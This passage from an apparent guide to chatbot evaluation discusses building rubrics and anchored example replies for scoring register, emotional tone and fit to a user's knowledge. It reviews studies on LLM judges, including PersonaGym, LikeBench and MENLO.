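People can often tell which score an example was meant to illustrate, even if they did not write it. In *Behavioral expectations* (1976), 56 students rated 39 examples that other raters had contributed to support their own ratings, and the students' scores agreed closely with the original ones. Raters could add examples to a chatbot rubric in the same way, by noting the line that decided a score and passing it to the next group of sorters.

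Retranslation can't show what a rubric is missing. Colquitt and colleagues point out that neither of their measures shows whether a scale leaves out part of what it is meant to cover. If nobody collected a reply that was too casual, judges may assign every example to its intended level, and the rubric will still have no place for such a reply.

### One fixed ladder or new examples for every question

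A rater whose only example replies are about rice may struggle to apply them to a question about a divorce. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* gave unsuitable anchors as one possible reason a scale worked less well in a new setting, and a new topic could have a similar effect. The alternative is to have a language model write five new examples for every question.

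*PersonaGym*, by Samuel and colleagues, uses a language model to write the example replies. A chatbot plays a character, such as an environmental lawyer from Australia, and answers questions on five criteria, one of which is "linguistic habits". For each question, the language model receives the character, the question, and a rubric with level descriptions but no examples, and writes one answer for each score. Two other models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, then score the chatbot's answer by deciding which example it most resembles, and the final score is the average of the two. The test measures whether a chatbot sounds like its character, not whether it suits a user, but the scoring method would work for either.

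*MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training role-playing chatbots, prints the linguistic-habits rubric in full. The rubric would fail several of the tests above. Its levels run from "almost no alignment" through "minimal" and "moderate" to "perfectly captures", and each covers syntax, tone and vocabulary together. A 5 also requires the reply to show how the character would speak in virtually any context, which no single reply can do. Because the descriptions are so loose, the scores depend heavily on the generated examples.

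*PersonaGym* has 10,000 questions and so 50,000 examples, one for each score, which is too many to check by hand. Each question also has its own set of examples, so a 4 on one question may be worth a 3 on another, which anchors are supposed to prevent.

Samuel and colleagues compared the models' scores with human ones. Five people scored 1,500 answers with the same rubric and agreed well among themselves (a multi-rater kappa of 0.71). On linguistic habits, the rank correlation between human and model scores was 0.84 for one chatbot's answers, 0.74 for another's and 0.56 for a third's. These figures are respectable, but the people and models used the same rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric was right.

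In one printed case, three chatbots played a 22-year-old writer from London describing a painting to a friend. Models scored their answers 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0, while people scored them 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Samuel and colleagues note that only one answer used any British expressions and that none had the sophistication they expected of a writer.

In the other case, people and models both gave 4.5, the highest score of the three, to the chatbot playing the Australian lawyer, which opened its courtroom speech with "G'day, Your Honor". A real barrister is unlikely to say this. Raters using the rubric give credit for signs of the character but have no way to record too many of them, so a caricature can score well with both people and models.

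Other uses of the criterion give more reason for caution. When Liao and colleagues replaced their main judge with Claude, GPT-4o's score for linguistic habits dropped from 4.41 to 3.78, while its scores for expected action, toxicity control and persona consistency moved by 0.12 at most. Their own 8-billion-parameter model dropped only from 4.40 to 4.26 on linguistic habits, so it went from a tie with GPT-4o to a lead of almost half a point. *PsyAgent* (2026) used *PersonaGym* to test a way of giving models more human-like personalities. Scores on three criteria rose for every model, but scores for linguistic habits changed little, rising for some models and falling for others. A character's way of talking may be harder to change than its opinions, or the rubric may not capture the change.

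For most teams, a small library of fixed ladders is the better choice. Five or six user messages, covering casual and formal users and a few kinds of topic, would need 25 or 30 example replies, which sorters can check in an afternoon. If a test is too varied for a library, the team can generate examples but should first put a random sample of them through retranslation.

### Whether examples improve an LLM judge

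All this work assumes that examples help the rater. For LLM judges, the most direct evidence comes from Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. They changed the rubrics they gave to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the models' scores followed those of people who had used the original rubrics.

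One task was scoring school essays from three assignments, each with four or five criteria, for a total of 13. The other was judging how well chatbots had followed instructions. For this task, three experts had given each of 250 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about each part of the instruction.

The judges scored the separate criteria under three conditions: all the criteria in one call (a single request to the model), one criterion per call, and one criterion per call with added context and three examples (one high, one middle and one low). For the essays, the context explained, among other things, how a committee picks sample essays and that unfinished essays should get credit for what is there.

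| Task | Judge | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: word choice | GPT-4o | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| | Llama | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Instructions: yes/no questions | GPT-4o | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| | Llama | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Word choice is the essay criterion closest to register. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain on it came when the examples and context were added, and this addition significantly improved the model's agreement with people on all 13 essay criteria. Because the examples and context were added together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

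Llama gained much less. Adding examples and context to separate calls significantly raised its agreement on two essay criteria and lowered it on three, including word choice. A team can't assume that a rubric that helps one judge will help another.

Separate calls are the safer recommendation. They significantly improved Llama's agreement on 11 of the 13 essay criteria, and they made a very large difference for both models on the yes/no questions. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early judgment influences later ones, much like the halo effect in supervisors' ratings. When the models answered all the yes/no questions together, they were heavily biased towards "yes". GPT-4o's essay results were mixed, with six criteria significantly better in separate calls and four better in a joint call. Three of those four were first or second on their lists, so a criterion's position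 may matter too.

Examples helped less with instruction following and made little difference on the yes/no questions. On the overall 1-to-5 scores, three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant. Huynh and colleagues suggest the yes/no result may reflect how closely the examples matched the text being judged. The example essays answered the same assignment as the essay being judged, whereas the example outputs came with different instructions and questions. If so, that is a reason to have a library with several topics rather than use the rice ladder for a question about a divorce.

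Explaining each example's score may also matter. The original rubrics for scoring an essay as a whole had 10 to 18 examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on the two assignments whose examples came with explanations of their scores, and rose on the one whose examples had none. The rubrics differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but a one-line explanation takes little effort to add.

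No rubric can make a judge agree with people who disagree among themselves. On the overall instruction-following scores without examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.792 where all three experts gave the same score, 0.559 where only two did, and 0.220 where all three differed.

Nobody has shown that these results hold for tone. Huynh and colleagues list dialogue quality among the tasks they did not test, and there is reason to expect different results. A judge can score word choice mostly from the essay itself, but whether a reply fits also depends on the user. The correct order of the five rice replies can reverse for a different user, so an example helps only if the judge also considers whom it was written for. The human raters in the study never used the edited rubrics, so the study can't show whether examples help people. A higher tau also doesn't mean that the judge and the human raters gave the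 same scores.

A team can test its own rubric with fairly little work. It needs about a hundred replies that people have already scored. The judge scores each reply twice, once with only the level descriptions and once with the example replies added. If the examples don't bring the judge's scores closer to the human scores, the team should leave them out.

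## Scoring formality and emotional tone

A user writes, "ugh landlord just put my rent up £200, so stressed rn". One chatbot answers, "lol classic landlord. Just move somewhere cheaper." Another answers, "I am sorry to hear that. An increase of that size would worry anyone. Shall we examine whether your landlord is permitted to do this?" The first reply matches the user's informal style but makes light of their stress. The second takes the stress seriously but is too formal.

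Register and emotional tone need separate scores, but some features signal both. "Lmao" is slang, which suggests a casual register, and it also shows that the user is laughing. A rater could easily penalise a reply twice for missing it. Deciding beforehand which features count towards which score helps prevent this. Exclamation marks and capitals mostly show strength of feeling, so they fit better under emotional tone.

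### Signs of register a rater can check

| Sign | Casual | Formal | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | "it's", "don't" | "it is", "do not" | Neutral writing has them too, so their absence says more than their presence |
| Slang and shortenings | "rn", "tho", "knackered" | None | Slang dates quickly and varies by region |
| Emoji and emoticons | 😂, xD | None | Some chatbots use emoji as bullet points, which isn't casual |
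| Sentence length | Short sentences and fragments | Long sentences with several clauses | Length also depends on how much there is to explain |
| Forms of address | "hey", "mate" | "Dear Dr Osei" | Many chat messages have none |
| Word choice | "get", "ask" | "obtain", "enquire" | Some subjects have only one word for a thing |

The formality rubric by Rahman and colleagues lists most of these signs, but it also counts technical language as formal. A plumber who writes "ballcock's knackered mate, want me to swap it?" is both technical and casual, so technical terms belong under knowledge adaptation.

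A rater should look for at least two kinds of evidence that agree. Missing capitals and typos are good evidence of how casual a user is, though few users would want a chatbot to copy them.

### The "lmao" ladder, level by level

The formality ladder in *LikeBench* is the one for the user who wrote "lmao" about *The 40-Year-Old Virgin*.

Level 5 requires a perfect match in vocabulary, sentence structure and formality, and in the user's own quirks of phrasing if the chatbot knows them. The example uses "Haha", "tho" and "xD" and quotes "Kelly Clarkson!!", which the hero yells while having his chest waxed.

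Level 4 allows minor inconsistencies. Its example is "Oh man, that movie is hilarious!" followed by a question about what the user thought of the lead actor. At level 3 the mismatch is noticeable but not disruptive, as in "That's a funny movie! I like that one too."

At level 2, the register is often inappropriate and makes the user uncomfortable. The example reply calls the film "a significant comedy film" and asks, "Did you find it amusing?" At level 1, the reply shows no awareness of register. The example is, "Yes, that movie is really funny. Which scene did you like most?"

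The scores for the last two replies look swapped. The reply at 1 is plain and fairly friendly, while the reply at 2 sounds like an encyclopedia entry. The printed explanation for the 1 is that the reply keeps a "professional, detached vibe" and misses the "lmao". The reply at 2 also misses it, because it asks whether the film amused a user who is already laughing.

The odd order may arise partly because each level's description also covers generic phrasing, from a reply that reflects the user's quirks at 5 to a "fully generic tone" at 1. The reply at 1 is the most generic of the five, since it would suit any comedy. But generic phrasing can't explain the whole order either, because the reply at 2 names the director and the year and is more specific than the reply at 3. The order seems to combine formality and specificity, and a rater has to guess how much weight each gets. All seven *LikeBench*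 rubrics penalise generic replies in some way, so a bland reply can lose marks on several criteria for a single fault.

The level 4 explanation also mistakenly lists contractions as a strength of the reply, which has none. The only contractions in the example replies are "That's" at level 3 and "It's" at level 2. A judge that followed this explanation and counted contractions would rank those two replies highest.

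The rubric also has no clear place for a reply that is too casual. It lists "May overcompensate in formality matching" at level 3, beside replies that match only some of the time, so overcompensating and falling short can get the same score. It gives no rule for scoring extreme overcompensation. Of the five models that Rahman and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the highest average for formality matching (4.04) and Qwen3 235B the lowest (2.45), but the scores don't show whether Qwen3 was too formal or too casual.

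### A corrected ladder

The ladder below is for the same user. Every reply says that the film is funny, names the waxing scene as a favourite and asks for the user's own. This one earns a 5:

> Haha, that movie's so funny. The waxing scene's the best part for loads of people. What's yours?

The other replies move away from it in two directions. The F column uses the same features and scoring rule as the ladder about freezing rice. The C column counts internet slang, emoji and emoticons together as "items". The user's message has one, "lmao", so a reply with one or none isn't too casual.

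| Score | Too formal (F) | Too casual (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | *Plain words, nothing chatty.* Yes, that movie's very funny. The waxing scene's the best part for many people. What's yours? | *Two items or more.* Haha omg, that movie's so funny. The waxing scene's the best part for loads of people. What's yours tho? |
| 3 | *Uncontracted forms.* Yes, that movie is very funny. The waxing scene is the best part for many people. What is yours? | *An item in every sentence.* Haha omg, that movie's so funny. The waxing scene's the best part for loads of people ngl. What's yours tho? |
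| 2 | *Formal words.* Yes, that movie is most amusing. The waxing scene is the highlight for numerous viewers. What is yours? | *Two in every sentence.* Haha omg, that movie's so funny lol. The waxing scene's the best part for loads of people ngl 😂. What's yours tho 👀 |
| 1 | *Impersonal phrasing.* Yes, that movie is considered most amusing. The waxing scene is regarded by numerous viewers as the highlight. Which scene is preferred? | *Three or more in every sentence.* Haha omg, that movie's so funny lol 💀. The waxing scene's the best part for loads of ppl ngl fr 😂. What's urs tho 👀 lol |

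In the C column, the rater chooses the lowest row that fits. A reply with features from both columns, such as "omg lol, that movie is most amusing and the highlight for numerous viewers", gets the lower of the two scores and both letters, so a developer can tell an inconsistent reply from one that is slightly off throughout.

On this scale, some of the *LikeBench* replies would get different scores. The encyclopedia reply stays at 2 F, but "Yes, that movie is really funny" rises from 1 to 4 F because its register is only a little plain. Its main fault is not sharing the user's amusement, which a rater can mark under emotional tone. The reply that begins "Oh man" gets a 5. The reply that *LikeBench* calls a perfect match gets 4 C because it answers a single "lmao" with both "xD" and "tho".

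That last result is debatable, since plenty of users would enjoy the reply. The border between 5 and 4 C is a guess until casual users have sorted the examples. It also depends on how many such items the user includes, since two would be restrained in a reply to someone who puts three emoji in every message.

### Recognising a feeling and matching its strength

The emotional adaptation rubric uses a single scale to score both whether a reply recognises what the user feels and whether it responds with suitable strength.

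In the example, a user writes, "I finally got into MIT!" The reply that scores 1 only asks, "When does your class start?" The reply that scores 2 says "That's nice" and warns about the challenging curriculum. The reply that scores 3 offers congratulations and adds, "You must be happy about it." It names the user's feeling, so it already meets the first requirement. Above that score, the replies mainly become more enthusiastic, from "Wow, congratulations!" at 4 to "YAAAY, THAT'S AMAZING!!" at 5.

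The user typed one exclamation mark and no capitals except those in "I" and "MIT". According to the explanation at 4, the reply is slightly more measured than the user's "peak enthusiasm", but the message doesn't show how high that peak is. Raters could learn from this scale that the loudest reply is the best one and that warmth has to be casual, because "acceptance" and "accomplishment" appear at 3 and "congrats" at 5. Someone who wrote "I am delighted to say that MIT has offered me a place" should get an equally warm reply, but not a loud one.

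A reply should not match the intensity of some feelings. If a user writes "exam in an hour and im totally panicking", the reply should recognise the panic but stay calm. "Oh no!!! That's terrifying!!!" matches the user's intensity and would probably make things worse. Under the rubric, empathy should suit the situation, but the only example is good news, where matching the user's excitement works.

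It would be clearer to score acknowledgment and emotional intensity separately. The rater first records, yes or no, whether the reply acknowledges the user's feeling. If it does, the rater scores from 1 to 5 how well the reply's intensity suits the user, adding a letter for too flat or too strong. The level descriptions should specify that a reply to good news should roughly match the user's excitement, while a reply to panic or rage should be steadier than the user.

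The *LikeBench* results also give a reason to score emotional tone separately from formality. DeepSeek R1 scored clearly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on emotional adaptation (3.72 against 3.30) but slightly lower on formality matching (3.34 against 3.46), where the difference was well within the margin of error.

### Rating formality in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots write like native speakers in 47 language varieties, including four kinds of English. The researchers, mostly at Meta, wrote prompt templates in English, such as one asking how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering. Native speakers translated the templates and filled in local names and holidays. Chatbots wrote two replies to each prompt, and at least three people rated both replies from 1 to 5. This produced 6,423 pairs of replies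 and 81,014 annotations.

*MENLO* defines "tone" as being helpful, insightful, engaging and fair. It puts formality under "localised tone", along with cultural relevance, humour and linguistic nuance. A reply can score well on "tone" and still be a bad idea. In one example, a Danish user asks how to read microtext on their wrist during an exam. A reply that refused and praised honest effort got a 2, while one that gave tips for doing it discreetly got a 4.

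The rubric for formality and politeness measures whether a reply's register suits the context. As with the delivery note, the suitable register may not be the user's own. A reply scores 3 if it makes no serious errors of formality but doesn't use the most appropriate markers or phrases. This is more precise than "a little off" because a rater can name a better marker. The other levels are weaker because overly formal and overly informal replies both get a 1, and 4 and 5 differ mainly in the words "good" and "excellent". Levels 4 and 5 also require suitable formatting, for example in a letter, so a rater has to weigh layout against wording.

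Whitehouse and colleagues used an outside firm to recruit raters, where possible from places where the language is commonly spoken, and to check their identity, location and fluency. For 43 of the language varieties, the team also hired an expert after a 30-minute interview in the language. Raters who scored below 80% on practice tests that the researchers had already marked had to train again. The practice examples were in English, however, so passing didn't show that someone could apply the formality rubric in another language, such as Thai.

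Agreement was high: Krippendorff's alpha for localised tone was 0.83 overall, 0.80 for Korean and 0.85 for German. These figures cover all four parts of localised tone, so they may overstate agreement on formality, on which people often agree less.

Clearer instructions seem to have improved agreement between raters. In a pilot in five languages, even the researchers struggled to agree on localised tone, and 75% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other. After they revised the prompts, guidelines and rating software, this rose to 84%. German rose from 74% to 92%, but Italian fell from 79% to 71%. The measure is lenient, since two people choosing scores at random would be within one point 52% of the time.

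LLM judges did worse. The table shows how often each of four judges exactly matched the human score for localised tone. In the "labels only" columns, the judge saw the names of the five levels without descriptions.

| Judge | One reply, labels only | One reply, rubric | One reply, rubric and three scored examples | Two replies, labels only | Two replies, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 33.1% | 36.6% | 45.3% | 45.9% |
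| GPT-4.1 | 33.4% | 36.6% | 37.5% | 48.0% | 46.1% |
| o3 | 40.8% | 41.9% | 42.1% | 45.4% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 33.9% | 44.6% | 46.7% |

The rubric helped a little when a judge saw one reply, and the three examples added another 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Seeing two replies to the same prompt helped more than the rubric or the examples, even though the judge still scored each reply separately and had no human scores for reference. When judges saw two replies, adding the rubric raised the figures for two judges and lowered them for the other two.

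A team already comparing chatbots can show the judge two replies at a time and ask for a score for each. But a stiff reply may look better beside an even stiffer one, so the team should pair each chatbot with a variety of others.

Agreement also rose when Whitehouse and colleagues trained Llama 4 Scout on the human ratings. The model then matched the human score for localised tone about 53% of the time, up from 44%.

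The researchers then used a trained judge to improve a small chatbot, and measured the gain on fluency, tone and localised tone in ten languages. The average score from human raters rose by 0.36 points, from 3.31 to 3.67, while a different trained judge put the gain at 0.86. The researchers suspect that LLM judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. If they are right, a team that relies on an LLM judge for formality should have people check the replies it scores highest, because those would be the most likely to contain overdone slang.

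### Languages with politeness in the grammar

Korean speakers have to choose a verb ending that shows how formal they are being, which English speakers can often leave vague. *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026) lists six speech styles that show the relationship between speaker and listener, two of which are now less common. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants from the university KAIST and BMW, uses three of them: *hae* (casual), *haeyo* (polite but relaxed) and *hapsyo* (polite and formal).

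An English formality scale can't represent these choices, even in a good translation. *Haeyo* is both informal and polite, so it has no natural place on a single scale from casual to formal. Two speakers also don't have to use the same style. An older customer may use *hae* to a young shop clerk, but it would be rude for the clerk to use it back. A Korean rubric should therefore first state which speech style the chatbot ought to use, instead of asking "Did the assistant match how casual I was?" *LoCar* assigns one of the three styles to each reply, and raters answer yes or no to whether the reply keeps to it.

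People easily agreed on this, but LLM judges often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a mechanical step. A language model splits the reply into sentences, and the system checks each ending. If any ending is wrong, the reply fails. Otherwise, it goes on to the LLM judges. Agreement with human raters rose from 0.69 to 0.94. For one judge, GPT-5-mini, it rose by 52 percentage points on *hapsyo* and by only 8 on *hae*. The check relies on Korean sentence endings, so other languages would need their own.

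German has a smaller version of the problem. A chatbot has to address the user with either the familiar *du* or the formal *Sie*. Someone translating the "lmao" ladder would have to pick one for "Which scene did you like most?", although the English "you" could be either. If the translator used *Sie* throughout, even the reply at 5 would sound odd to a casual user. A German ladder should first sort replies by whether they use the right pronoun, then use contractions and word choice to separate the ones that do.

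Some settings call for more than one score, because an email can have flawless honorifics and still make its request too bluntly. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examined GPT-4.5's translations of English emails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor, and coded formality, directness and softening language separately.

*MENLO* offers some evidence that skill at judging English doesn't carry over to other languages. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the ratings for all the languages, its exact matches on localised tone rose from 42.5% to 47.4%. When they trained it only on the English ratings, its exact matches fell to 41.3%. The English set was much smaller, which may explain part of the difference.

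### The European scale for language learners

Language teachers use the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR) to grade learners from A1, for beginners, to C2. The Council of Europe's *CEFR Illustrative Descriptor Scales* include one for "sociolinguistic appropriateness", which covers politeness, register and social cues.

At A1 a learner can greet people and say please and thank you. At B1 they can handle many everyday exchanges "in a neutral register". At B2 they begin to choose between registers and can be polite in a formal or informal one, but may not always separate the two correctly. A C1 learner can sustain a formal, informal or colloquial register as the setting requires.

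A chatbot rubric could borrow from one of the scale's B2 descriptions, which says the learner can keep up relationships with proficient speakers without "unintentionally amusing or irritating them". This is easier to judge than "register feels comfortable", and it covers chatbots that try too hard as well as stiff ones. But the scale wouldn't work as a rubric for single replies. Its C1 level also includes humour, irony and cultural references, which a chatbot rubric should score separately, and it describes only what learners can do, so it can't record whether a mistake was too formal or too casual.

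The larger difference is that the CEFR rates a person's range over many situations. A chatbot that answers everyone in the same plain, friendly English might get 4 F from casual users and 4 C from formal ones, a good average of 4. A person who could use only a neutral register would be at B1 on the CEFR. A team can test a chatbot's range by sending the same request in a casual and a formal version, as Kou and colleagues did, and checking whether the register of the reply changes.

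## Scoring the fit to a user's knowledge

A rater can see how formally a user writes but has to infer what the user knows. A medical student revising for an exam and a patient opening their first test results could both ask, "What does a ferritin of 12 mean?" (ferritin is a blood measure of stored iron), but they need different answers. Before reading the reply, the rater should therefore note how much the user seems to know about the subject and what suggests it.

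### Estimating what a user knows

The user's reactions to earlier answers are usually the best evidence. Replies like "Yes, I know what ferritin is, I meant the cutoff" and "sorry, what's ferritin?" make clear whether the user knows the term.

A user's question can also show how much they know. Someone who asks why the sky is blue and not violet may have noticed a gap in the usual explanation that air scatters short wavelengths of light most. Violet light has a shorter wavelength than blue, so that explanation alone predicts a violet sky.

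Vocabulary is less reliable evidence of knowledge because people copy terms they don't understand. The patient could have copied "ferritin" from the test report. A term is stronger evidence when the user reasons with it, as in "could an infection be pushing my ferritin up?"

A job title is weak evidence of what a user knows unless the job covers the subject of the question, since a heart surgeon may know nothing about mortgages. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether models make this distinction. In three small open models, they found a pattern of internal activity that separates statements like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" from statements like "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They then added a user's profession to work-related questions from 20 occupations. For nearly all the occupations, the pattern was stronger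 when the profession was relevant to the question than when it was unrelated.

The pattern also shifted with details that are not evidence of expertise, such as the user's race or income. The reading level of the answers changed with income, but little with race or gender. An LLM judge could make the same mistake when it estimates what a user knows, so a team should instruct it to ignore such details or remove them from its input.

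Degrees are a rough guide to what a person knows, even within a subject. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, tested explanations on people grouped by their highest qualification, but noted that people in the same group may know different things.

The estimate should also be coarse. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort the users in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into five levels, from novice to expert. When three of the researchers labelled 150 conversations, they found five levels very hard to tell apart and used three instead: beginner, intermediate and expert. On that scale, the model's labels matched theirs at least 70% of the time. The model had put 63.9% of users in the lowest of the five levels, but some of them may have written too little to show what they knew. A rater should be able to record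 "can't tell" for users who write too little to judge.

### The PhD student and the violet sky

In Rahman and colleagues' knowledge adaptation rubric, a 5 means a perfect match to the user's expertise, "neither condescending nor overwhelming". A 4 means generally well calibrated, a 3 means inconsistently matched, a 2 means frequently too simple or too complex, and a 1 means a complete mismatch.

Words like "sometimes" and "frequently" suit a whole conversation, but the rater has to score each reply separately. A 5 also requires the chatbot to adjust smoothly to the user's responses, which it can't do in its first reply. The simulated user judges whether the explanation was at a level "I like", which isn't quite the same as a level the user can follow and learn from.

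The example is the PhD student who asks why the sky is blue instead of violet. The word counts below leave out the list numbers in the last reply.

| Score | Words | What the reply tells the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Blue light scatters more, and that's how our eyes see it |
| 2 | 29 | Blue light bounces around more, our eyes see it better than violet, and it's a bit like a prism |
| 3 | 40 | The cause is Rayleigh scattering, which is strongest at short wavelengths, but our eyes are more sensitive to blue and the sun emits more of it |
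| 4 | 59 | The same points as the reply at 3, and that air molecules do the scattering |
| 5 | 81 | The same points again, with a formula, wavelength ranges and a remark about absorption in the atmosphere |

Rayleigh scattering is the scattering of light by particles much smaller than its wavelength. The replies get longer at every level, so a rater could rank all five by counting words. The replies at levels 3 and 4 contain almost the same physics and differ mainly in length.

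The weaker replies also have faults unrelated to depth. The reply scored 1 never mentions violet, so it doesn't answer the question. The reply scored 2 makes a misleading comparison, because a prism separates colours by bending them, not scattering them. A rater who learns from these examples could reward length, accuracy or completeness and still reproduce every score.

The example also doesn't give the student's field. The notes beside the scores refer to "PhD-level detail" and "a PhD audience", as if all PhD students knew the same things. A student of medieval history might find the reply scored 5 hard to follow, while a student of optics would have learned most of it years ago.

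The physics in the reply at 5 is mostly correct. Rayleigh scattering is proportional to 1/λ⁴, where λ is the wavelength, so air scatters light at 415 nanometres, the middle of the reply's violet range, about 1.6 times as strongly as light at about 468 nanometres, the middle of its blue range. Sunlight does contain less violet than blue, and our eyes are less sensitive to violet.

The third factor in the reply, "atmospheric absorption properties in the UV-to-violet transition region", is vague about what the air absorbs and how much, and it is probably wrong. Clean air absorbs very little violet light, and ozone's strong absorption is further into the ultraviolet. The reply also leaves out that skylight is a mixture of all the visible colours, and that the eye's colour-sensing cells, the cones, respond to it much as they would to blue light mixed with white. An expert would want to know this.

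A rater who doesn't know the physics may give the absorption remark credit for sounding advanced. Accuracy therefore needs a separate check by someone qualified, so that the knowledge score covers only how well the explanation suits the user.

Of the seven criteria, knowledge adaptation had the highest average score across the five chatbots (3.84). GPT-5 scored highest, at 4.40, though it lost marks for long answers. Chatbots may be good at adapting to a user's knowledge, but a rubric whose best example is also its longest could produce the same result.

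### Recording "too simple" and "too advanced" separately

Joshi and colleagues asked people whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether that concept connected to something they already knew. A rubric can use both questions. An explanation with nothing new is too simple, and one whose new concepts don't connect to anything the user knows is too advanced.

Their own example is also about the sky. Someone with high-school physics would learn nothing new from an explanation that sunlight "hits little bits of air and gets scattered". An explanation that begins with a "solar zenith angle (SZA) of 90°" introduces plenty of unfamiliar material without explaining it.

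A rater can therefore add S for too simple or A for too advanced to any score below 5. The scale below is for replies to a beginner who writes, "Why is the sky blue and not violet? I never did physics and I get lost when people say 'wavelength'." To score a reply, the rater counts the technical terms and symbols that the reply doesn't explain and the user hasn't shown they understand.

| Score | Unexplained terms | Example reply |
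|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces violet around the sky most, then blue. But sunlight has less violet than blue in it, and our eyes pick up violet less well, so the sky looks blue to us. |
| 4 A | One | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the shortest wavelengths around most: violet, then blue. But sunlight has less violet than blue in it, and our eyes pick up violet less well, so the sky looks blue to us. |
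| 3 A | Two | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and Rayleigh scattering is strongest at the shortest wavelengths: violet, then blue. But sunlight has less violet than blue in it, and our eyes pick up violet less well, so the sky looks blue to us. |
| 2 A | Three | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and Rayleigh scattering is strongest at the shortest wavelengths: violet, then blue. But solar irradiance is lower in the violet than in the blue, and our eyes pick up violet less well, so the sky looks blue to us. |
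| 1 A | Four or more | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and Rayleigh scattering is proportional to 1/λ⁴, so it is strongest at the shortest wavelengths: violet, then blue. But solar irradiance is lower in the violet than in the blue, and photopic sensitivity is lower there too, so the sky looks blue to us. |

All five replies give the same correct explanation. They range from 40 words for the best reply to 50 for the worst, so a rater who rewards length or technical language will rank the worst reply first.

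A chatbot can still teach a beginner new words. A term doesn't count against the chatbot if it comes with a definition, as in "wavelength, the distance from one crest of the wave to the next". In a long answer, the rater should count undefined terms per paragraph.

Replies that are too simple need a different measure, because they may not contain any particular kind of word. The rater can estimate how much of the reply repeats what the user has already shown they know. A passing reminder is harmless, so a reply with one can still get a 5. The score is 4 S if about a quarter of the reply is repetition, 3 S for about half, 2 S for three-quarters and 1 S for all of it.

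Suppose an optics student asks, "I know scattering goes as 1/λ⁴, so why isn't the sky violet?" The *LikeBench* reply that earned a 5 spends more than half its words on scattering or on summing up, so it would get about a 3 S. This reply would get a 5:

> Skylight is a mixture of all the visible wavelengths, not pure violet, and your cones respond to it roughly as they would to blue light plus white.

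Some replies have both faults. A chatbot might tell the beginner that the sun is very bright and then mention "irradiance" without explaining it. The rater should give both letters and the lower of the two scores, as on the formality ladder.

The cutoffs in both directions are guesses until people who know about as much as the intended user have sorted the examples.

### When extra explanation gets in the way

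Research on learning gives a reason to count explaining too much as a fault, even though an expert can ignore a definition. In 2003 the educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the expertise reversal effect, in which teaching methods that work for novices stop helping, or even do harm, as learners gain knowledge.

Some of the evidence came from trainee electricians, who at first learned best from wiring diagrams with built-in written explanations but, after more training, did better with the diagram alone. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Novices need the text to understand the diagram, but for more experienced trainees who don't need it, reading it and matching it to what they already know takes attention away from the task.

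By the same reasoning, a pharmacist who asks about one drug interaction shouldn't have to search for it among three paragraphs on what the drug is for. But Kalyuga and colleagues studied how much people learned, and someone reading a chatbot's reply can often skip a paragraph. Their finding supports marking down a reply that buries the answer, but gives weaker grounds for penalising a short definition in brackets.

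The Copilot conversations also suggest that knowledgeable users dislike simple answers. Palta and colleagues used language models to estimate users' satisfaction as well as their expertise. Satisfaction fell when the user seemed more expert than the reply, and it was negative overall once the gap reached one level. The correlation between the gap and satisfaction was −0.29 for complex tasks, such as analysing or creating something, but only −0.04 for simple tasks, so a plain answer to a simple factual question probably bothers few experts.

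Users at every level seemed happier with replies that the model classed as proficient or expert. This may only mean that everyone likes a well-informed answer, because the definition of an expert reply included accurate facts, relevant examples and good sources, and a clear explanation for beginners can have all of these. Replies could still be too advanced for some users.

Users also wrote more when the reply was close to their own level. Palta and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement, although people also write more when they have to ask again. Since the study only observed conversations, it can't show that the level of the replies caused either result.

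### Whether chatbots reach the level they aim for

Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 400 "why" questions for three kinds of reader: people with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Other people then read each answer without knowing whom it was for and chose the reader it suited. Their choice matched the intended reader only about half the time, and they took most of the answers to be for high-school readers. For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations from websites, and the choice matched the intended reader for 79% of those.

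Three other models had a similar problem. All four wrote longer answers with rarer words for better-educated readers. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary-school readers and 8.5 for graduates. But on standard readability formulas, which use measures such as sentence length and word difficulty, many of the answers for different readers scored in the same high-school-to-college range. So a longer answer isn't necessarily more advanced, and a rater who judges by length will often be wrong.

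In the study with the two questions about new concepts, people with graduate degrees in physics fared worst. They found only 19% of GPT-4's graduate-level explanations both new and connected to what they knew.

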